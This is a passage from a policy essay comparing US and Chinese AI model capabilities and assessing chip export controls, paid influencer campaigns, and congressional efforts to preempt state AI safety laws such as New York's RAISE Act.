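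The gap was shorter for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4.

Two organizations outside the US government have reached similar figures. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and every model that has led it since 2023 has been American.

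| Source | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

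Epoch AI's last figure covers open-weight models, which the public can download, from any country. It is a fair stand-in for China in 2026 because the strongest open-weight models that CAISI tested were Chinese. UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, so the gap there has narrowed.

These figures are all less exact than they look, because companies release models weeks or months apart and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in June, and the best American models scored 98 in December and 104 in February. The lag is six months counting from December, but four counting from February. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance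 between the lines.

In Epoch AI's data, the same gap in ability can come out as four months or seven, depending on the method. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on Epoch's index. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures may differ because progress sped up in 2026, or because a few large American releases opened the gap quickly.

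All these estimates are also based on public releases. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected cybersecurity defenders. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the real US lead is longer than estimated.

### Headlines about a vanished lead

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, seemed to close the gap suddenly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40 percent less. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so a high rank is commercially important but doesn't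 measure the hardest tasks a model can do.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the think tank's Chris McGuire contrasted this assessment with Moonshot's claim to match the best American models. The assessment was preliminary, and it covered only cybersecurity, so it can't show how far behind Kimi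 K3 was at other work.

Cybersecurity is also where the gap soon caused the most concern. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter, and the bigger change was in access, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

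News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which tends to make it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent. These figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't show that the gap doubled and then halved. A small percentage can also hide a large difference in reliability. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 was only six points behind GPT-5.5 but made more than twice as many mistakes.

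The size of the lead in months matters more for the race argument. A safety rule that delayed American developers by one week in total would use up about 3 to 6 percent of a four-to-eight-month lead. A delay of several months could use up all of it.

### Price, adoption and other kinds of lead

American companies have been adopting Chinese models even though better American ones exist. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, reported for the Associated Press that Chinese models were becoming popular in the US because they are affordable and efficient. The House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that the US had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones at the price and performance businesses wanted. They acknowledged that much of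 this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it and build it into a product under another name.

China's DeepSeek seems to have become more competitive with American models on cost within a year. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost as well as performance. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

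Williams (2026), writing for the think tank CSIS in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open-weight Chinese models. Lighter safety rules for frontier developers would not obviously help. The House committees attribute the low Chinese prices partly to state investment funds and subsidized computing, and found that the developers were losing heavily. American companies that want a cheap model they can modify need someone to build one, and the committees' recommendations begin with building that American alternative. None of the five headings in their recommendations mentions state AI laws.

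According to Caixin Global's AI-generated digest of the Stanford report, the US had $285.9 billion in private investment and 50 notable models to China's 30. China led in publications, with 41 percent of the top papers, and in robots. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the US. That can partly make up for weaker chips, since a developer with plenty of power can run more of them if it can get them.

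### What computing power buys

American developers' biggest advantage is their access to advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. According to Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited by ChinaTechNews.com, American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach and may give up some performance.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 show how large the difference can be. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, an American model released in July. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, released in September, and Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November. Grok 4 thus took more than 30 times as much computing as Qwen3-Max and almost 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet the three models scored 147.4, 145.3 and 145.1 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping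 margins of error. (Epoch AI labels the computing figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.)

A company a few months behind the leader can get close to the leader's results with much less computing power, because methods improve and it can learn from what the leader has released. But computing power still limits how many experiments a company can run, how large its next model can be and how many customers it can serve, and a single training figure doesn't measure those limits.

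Developers that are behind learn some of what they know directly from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. A developer that relies on distillation can catch up quickly but would have trouble overtaking the model it copies.

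tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what comes from domestic talent, data and computing and what comes from the US. They count smuggled chips, distillation and espionage in the American part. They argue that for anyone considering a slowdown, the important question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down, which the current gap doesn't answer. If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, an American slowdown would slow China too. If most of it is homegrown, China would keep closing the gap at nearly the same speed. The race argument usually assumes that most of it is homegrown, and the published measurements can't settle this.

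### The case for export controls and the case for selling

The US introduced export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The chip controls limit what Chinese developers can buy now, while the equipment controls limit how quickly Chinese manufacturers can replace those imports. Both take time to work, because chips that a company already owns keep running for years.

People who favor strict controls, including Anthropic and Public First, see computing power as the part of the American lead that the government can most easily protect. Ideas spread through papers and former employees, and anyone can copy an open-weight model in minutes, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. In their view, selling China better chips gives up the main American advantage for one company's revenue. Controls also restrict Chinese developers without requiring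 anything of American AI companies, although they cost American chipmakers sales.

Nvidia and parts of the Trump administration reply that a ban would give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market. Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei could use the revenue from sales to improve the chips and compete abroad. If the developers keep buying from Nvidia, they stay dependent on American hardware and the software that goes with it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's sales would also help pay for its next generation of chips.

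Beijing appears to have a similar plan for American customers. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. The committees treat this as a threat, so they evidently think dependence on a rival's technology can be powerful.

But a chip, like an open-weight model, keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. A Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips could train models on them for years even if Washington later cut off new supplies, while China continued to develop its own chips. China would get the extra computing power immediately, but the United States would gain any influence later, and only if China failed to find a replacement. Beijing has at times discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which suggests that it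 sees dependence as a risk and intends to avoid it. The case for selling is therefore strongest for chips only slightly better than those China can make in quantity, and weakest for Nvidia's best.

The record since 2022 doesn't settle the dispute. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 even though it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means Americans need a license to supply it. Critics of the controls can cite this as evidence that they have failed. Supporters can answer that Z.ai might have caught up completely without them, and that smuggling is a reason for better enforcement.

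### Where the law stands

US policy has moved toward selling China AI chips. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

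A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026. It requires officials to decide case by case on licenses for chips like the H200, which they had previously been expected to refuse. An independent laboratory in the US has to test the chips before they go to China. A company's shipments there can't exceed half of what it sells to American customers, and it must show that American buyers won't go short. The government collects 25 percent through a tariff when the chips enter the US for testing.

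This arrangement appears to have still governed chip sales in December 2026. In mid-November, Model Republic still described support for Nvidia's sales to China as the administration's position. The Commerce Department can tighten or loosen the terms without a vote in Congress.

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would let Congress review and block licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

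### Near-identical attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act

A few days before that vote, more than a dozen conservative accounts on X attacked the bill within 27 hours of one another. Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, reported on January 17 that the posts looked like a coordinated campaign. Many used the same talking points, and two contained the same typo.

The typo is the most telling detail because people who follow the same politicians often repeat the same arguments but are much less likely to make the same spelling mistake independently. It suggests that at least two of the writers copied from each other or from a shared text, though it doesn't show that anyone paid them.

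In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. He wrote that one participant had recruited people for the firm. He also described similar posts in February against a Florida bill on data centers, several by people who had earlier promoted a film that was an Influenceable client. Johnston acknowledged that this was "not a smoking gun", since influencers who work with one firm may also work with others or join a campaign for free.

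Johnston named Nvidia as the clearest beneficiary of the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia had a motive, since it had lobbied against export controls and publicly opposed the bill. But he found no payment from the company and wrote that the source of the money remained unclear. The posts did not stop the bill in committee, if that was their aim.

### Following Urban Legend's links

Model Republic had better evidence for its November findings on Urban Legend, because the posts by more than 80 influencers contained tracking links. The links went through an address at mycreator.studio. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts that used this address, most of them unrelated to AI.

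Two facts tie the address to Urban Legend. In 2022 Wired identified another domain that the company used in its campaigns, and links from that domain had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. Many of the links also lead to pages whose URLs list "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and any that list another source also list Urban Legend.

The evidence of payment is more general. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023 includes terms for paying creators per click or sign-up. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links invited followers to become paid influencers through the company. Creators who used these links therefore probably expected to be paid for the traffic, but Model Republic has not published receipts for the AI posts.

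Some of the articles were probably also paid for. Four of the five on the site Trending Politics were in its "sponsored" category. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours of publication. That timing is easier to explain if someone planned the article and the links together, though a marketing company could have found a new article that quickly by chance.

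This evidence doesn't identify the clients. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests. Besides the articles on chip sales, influencers promoted the company's letter on open-weight AI and an interview with its longtime leader, Jensen Huang. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks. An advocacy group or political ally could have paid for a campaign that helped Nvidia without any money from the company.

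Some of the campaigns attacked "woke" AI companies or supported the administration's chip policy. Most of the others were friendly to the industry or hostile to regulation, though three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Model Republic's parent group criticizes the industry and chose what to investigate, but it published its data, so others can check the links even if they disagree about what the links prove.

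### Where Leading the Future stands on chips

Neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI appears to have taken a public position on selling chips to China. In its launch statement, the network opposed policies that would help China, but both sides of the debate over chip sales say they want to avoid helping China. Nvidia is not on the network's announced list of supporters.

Urban Legend has many clients, so the one labelled post in its campaigns that named Build American AI isn't evidence that the nonprofit paid for the posts on chip sales.

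The backers' views are no clearer. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that it wanted to keep China from using American AI systems, but the company denies funding the network. The venture capitalists among the donors may disagree with one another. One might want China to have fewer chips so that American companies stay ahead, while another might want Nvidia to sell freely so that it can invest more in the chips their start-ups use.

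The unsigned Upward News article called the H200 sales a move to ensure "American AI dominance". Anthropic gives much the same reason for wanting tighter controls. Wanting to beat China is therefore very little help to a voter deciding which policy to support, even on chips, which affect the American lead far more directly than state safety laws do. The "Team USA" script warned that China was trying to beat the US but didn't mention whether American companies should sell China AI chips.

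## The federal law the backers want in place of state rules

Leading the Future has left its position on chip sales open, but it has asked for a national AI law since it started. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, described the goal as a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". That description could fit either strict safety rules or hardly any rules.

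### How much the network has published

In their launch statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted, the organizers promised a "clear, high-level policy agenda" and said the network's nonprofits would develop policy and produce scorecards on legislation. The network's website was no more specific. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, it promoted "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" and promised to build "enduring infrastructure", apparently meaning a lasting political organization. When Build American AI started, Axios reported that the industry wanted uniform federal "guidelines", a word that could mean either binding or voluntary rules.

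A legislator turning this into a bill would still have to decide which companies it covered, what they had to test or disclose, who enforced it, and whether people harmed by an AI product could sue. Transformer examined the nonprofit's ads and website and also found no concrete details.

The vagueness may be deliberate, because a single national rule polls well as a general idea and the donors would probably disagree about the details. Citation Needed, a critic of the network, describes the aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. The network's treatment of actual bills is better evidence of its aims than its slogans or its critics' summaries, and New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example.

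### Moratorium, ceiling or floor

Congress could write a national law as a moratorium, a ceiling or a floor. A moratorium blocks state laws and puts no federal rules in their place. A ceiling replaces state laws with federal rules that states may not exceed. A floor sets a federal minimum and lets states demand more.

New York requires developers to report a serious AI incident within 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, a developer would have 15 days in most of the country but still only 72 hours in New York. If the federal deadline were a ceiling, the developer would have 15 days everywhere. Under a moratorium, Congress wouldn't set a deadline and New York couldn't enforce its own, so the developer wouldn't have to report the incident.

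A federal floor keeps the patchwork of state laws, although a company can often comply by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. A ceiling ends the patchwork but also keeps states from correcting Congress's mistakes, which could take years to fix. Companies that face many state laws have a reason to accept a federal one in exchange for relief. A moratorium weakens that reason, because companies that dislike regulation then only need to block the next federal bill.

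"One federal standard" could describe a ceiling or, loosely, a moratorium, but not a floor. Since 2025, most of the argument has been about whether the industry's allies were offering a ceiling or a moratorium.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its contents deal mainly with federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz attached the pause on state laws to a grant.

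The Senate Commerce Committee, which Senator Ted Cruz chairs, said Congress would provide $500 million for deploying AI, including $25 million for negotiating bulk contracts. A state that took any of the money would have to stop enforcing its AI restrictions for ten years. The committee stressed that this pause was voluntary and said states that declined the money would face no conditions. If all fifty states had taken equal shares of the remaining $475 million, each would have received only $9.5 million for the ten-year pause. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that under the bill's wording, states that refused could also lose their shares of a $42 billion broadband program.

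The committee's paper described beating China as a matter of "economic and national security". But the pause on state rules would also have covered rules for software that screens job applicants or tenants, which has little to do with who leads in advanced AI. A pause limited to state rules on training frontier models would have fit the argument better.

Opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision, and several Republicans in Congress supported child safety laws that it might have blocked. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for people's voices and likenesses, but she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz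 voted for removal once he had clearly lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

### The defense bill and the $10 million campaign

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 through the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Few members want to vote against that bill, so lawmakers often attach unrelated provisions that would have trouble passing on their own.

On November 18 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the US "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He added that without one, China would easily catch up in the AI race, and told Congress to put the standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. The same day Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, posted a picture of himself at the White House and said he was there to discuss a national framework, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million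 campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). The visit shows that he had access, but it doesn't prove he influenced Trump's post. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* noted, however, that the network's willingness to support Democrats annoyed the White House.

Six days later the network announced its $10 million campaign for a national policy, with advertisements on television, websites and social media. In a memo shared with CNBC, it also promised 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. That averages about 19 calls for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, which an office might barely notice, although the network could have directed most of them at a few undecided members. Leamer spoke of "broad public demand" for a uniform approach. Polls show broad support for a national rule, but not for stopping the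 states from regulating AI before Congress has written one.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, made roughly that point on CNBC the morning the campaign started. He said he strongly agreed that the US should eventually have a federal standard, but he objected to stopping the states before the federal government had solved the problem. Neither the campaign's slogan nor Trump's post addressed this timing.

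Republican leaders left the provision out of the defense bill in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling it "controversial" and saying both sides were "kind of dug in". He suggested that a later compromise might let states keep some authority. The same article describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was a leading defender of the states. ARI draws on donors concerned about AI safety and expects states to pass rules faster than Congress can. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First.

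The attempt failed partly because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans needed support from some Democrats, and they had no detailed federal rules to offer in return.

### Trump's December order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, within days of the defeat. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump used the order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and to try to attach conditions to federal money.

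The order creates an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce. The interstate commerce argument may be hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that restricted the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The order also limits states' access to some federal funding, including money from the broadband program, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The dispute over Cruz's plan had also involved broadband money, so the administration was using an order to apply a kind of pressure that the Senate had declined to put into law five months earlier.

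Trump opens the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by connecting AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains". He then makes the race argument without naming China, saying that the United States is in a race with "adversaries" and that American companies can win it only if they are free of cumbersome regulation.

In the order, Trump also instructed officials to write a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal law that would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the national standard was supposed to protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and keep communities safe. The earlier moratorium had lost votes over these subjects.

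The administration also put pressure on individual states. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill on frontier AI in early 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator. His case suggests that the administration can stop a bill in a Republican state with a letter, without any change in federal law, but that the bill's sponsor doesn't necessarily lose voters' support.

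### The White House's template for Congress

The recommendation came out on March 20, 2026. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, produced a four-page document with 27 recommendations in seven areas, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). They wanted existing agencies to handle oversight. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that the document covered every topic listed in the December order.

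They recommended that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, as well as control over where data centers may be built and how their own governments use AI. But they would lose any power to regulate AI development, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The White House called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

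AI development crosses state lines, which is a reason for Congress rather than California to write the rules on training, but not a reason to have no rules. *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, lists the template's seven areas as child protection, community impacts, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce development and preemption. None of them is about catastrophic risk from advanced models, the subject of the California and New York laws that the White House most wanted to displace. For frontier developers, the template was therefore close to a moratorium, even though it contained federal proposals on other matters.

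The document had no legal force. ZwillGen describes it as a request to Congress, and points to the repeated phrase "Congress should".

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed attempt at a federal ceiling, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office invited comments on the draft before its introduction as a formal bill.

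For three years, the draft would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it, and enforce general laws such as those against fraud, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. People could also still bring common-law claims, such as negligence suits.

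In exchange, developers would have federal duties much like those in California's SB 53. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they released a new model. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in danger. The 15-day deadline matches California's and would replace New York's shorter one.

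In other respects the draft is stricter than either state's law. It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could get their jobs back and receive double back pay.

The biggest addition is outside auditing. CAISI would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check that the company followed its own framework and judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, a judgment SB 53 leaves to the company. The auditor could then tell the government if the company's promises were inadequate.

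Much would depend on the auditors, who would be chosen and paid by the companies they examine. Financial audits work the same way, and the arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lacked independence, but the draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had approved. That protection might be necessary to persuade anyone to audit a system that could cause a billion dollars in damage, although it removes one reason to be careful.

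The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees. Congress would normally still have to provide the money in a spending bill. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal workers to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper".

Much of the rest of the draft concerns jobs. An employer would have to say in its 60-day notice of a mass layoff if AI was a substantial factor, and estimate AI's share of the job losses. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and study a program to help displaced workers, but the draft would not create one.

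China is only a small part of Trahan's summary. The US would form coalitions with friendly governments to promote American technical standards, and China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules. Obernolte spoke of continuing to lead the world, and Trahan spoke of setting the global standard. Both lines would fit into Leading the Future's advertising, but when the two sponsors announced the draft, neither argued that safety duties like the ones they were proposing would let China take the lead.

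### Which state laws it would replace

Trahan's office released a separate document naming the state laws affected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That term sounds softer than "preempt," but it has no separate legal effect because the draft does not distinguish between the two. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise treats all three as laws that Congress could displace.

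For frontier safety, companies would exchange state duties for federal ones that are mostly as strict or stricter. The federal replacement would be weaker for training data. California already requires companies to publish documentation of their training data, while the closest replacement in Trahan's summary is a pilot program in which a federal agency would design a template for documenting models and their data.

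The distinction between developing a model and deploying it would cause disputes. If a state required chatbots to refuse to give children instructions for self-harm, that would seem to be a rule on deployment, which the draft would allow. But a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could then argue that the state was regulating development. Critics told Roll Call that the preemption clause would reach further in practice than its wording suggested, and cases like this one make that plausible.

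According to Trahan's summary, the three-year limit applies only to preemption. The federal duties would continue afterward, and states could add to them again. Companies would presumably lobby to extend the preemption before it expires. Its critics would have to defeat an extension with only three years of experience as evidence and no state laws in force for comparison.

### The reactions to the draft

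House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates joined them. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a gift to the AI industry at workers' expense.

Carson, speaking for ARI, said preemption would be a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on AI legislation into a federal ceiling. That week ARI was running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same floor-and-ceiling comparison in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and said the draft would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection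 laws for "nothing in return".

The word "nothing" is hard to reconcile with the draft's mandatory audits and million-dollar daily fines. Most child safety laws also concern how companies deploy AI, which the draft would leave to the states. Carson's complaint is stronger, because it concerns laws that states haven't written yet. Companies release new models every few months, so three years is a long time, and a state that discovered a new danger in training could not act on it until the limit expired.

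Groups that focus on catastrophic risk were less hostile. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the audits and the attention to loss of control but did not think they justified preemption. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass the current version. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

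Parts of the industry disliked the draft too. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets and private records. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was skeptical of anything that imposed strict requirements on companies. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". In CNBC's July story, a month after the draft came out, Vlasto neither endorsed nor rejected it.

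These reactions help explain why a compromise has been so difficult. Companies want a federal law that overrides state rules and places only light duties on them, while most of their critics want federal duties that leave state rules in place. The draft included something each side had asked for, but also what that side most opposed.

Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting national rules on transparency, audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with a developer's size. Its sponsors again promised to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Few working days remained before the election, and CNBC considered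 any AI law unlikely that year.

### The network and New York's RAISE Act

Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, when his bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. The network called the bill ideological and harmful to American competitiveness, according to *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move* on the news aggregator Particle.news. At that stage, the bill allowed penalties of up to $30 million and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

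Hochul persuaded lawmakers to accept lower penalties and weaker reporting requirements, which brought the law closer to California's. CNBC reported that the network then supported the final law but still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

Leading the Future accepts a state law that makes companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so the charge that it opposes all regulation is wrong. It also can't believe that every state law on frontier AI endangers the American lead over China, or it would have gone on opposing this one. It must object to stricter duties, or to the prospect of many states writing their own rules.

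It gave up little by supporting the amended act, however, because by then the realistic alternative was a tougher bill. Legislators in other states could also see from the spending against Bores that a sponsor who starts with a strong bill and accepts a compromise may still face a multimillion-dollar campaign.

### Public First's position

Public First has defended state laws and fought attempts to preempt them, but it doesn't reject preemption in principle. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". A month earlier, he had called the Obernolte-Trahan draft a generational mistake, so he evidently didn't consider it comprehensive enough.

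In principle, both networks could support a federal law that replaced state ones, but they disagree about how strict it would have to be. Public First can wait while states legislate, because the laws it likes stay in force. Leading the Future has more reason to hurry, because state laws become harder to replace once companies have adapted to them and voters have come to expect them. Vlasto told CNBC that Congress should act "now and urgently", while the technology was still young.

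### After the midterms

Before the November 2026 election, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. Republicans will then no longer decide which bills reach the floor, which makes another moratorium very unlikely.

Democrats may prefer a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC in July that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He also said that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set its federal privacy standard as a floor. If they wrote an AI law the same way, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and other states could pass stricter rules. The industry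 would then have a national standard but not the relief from state laws that it wanted from one.

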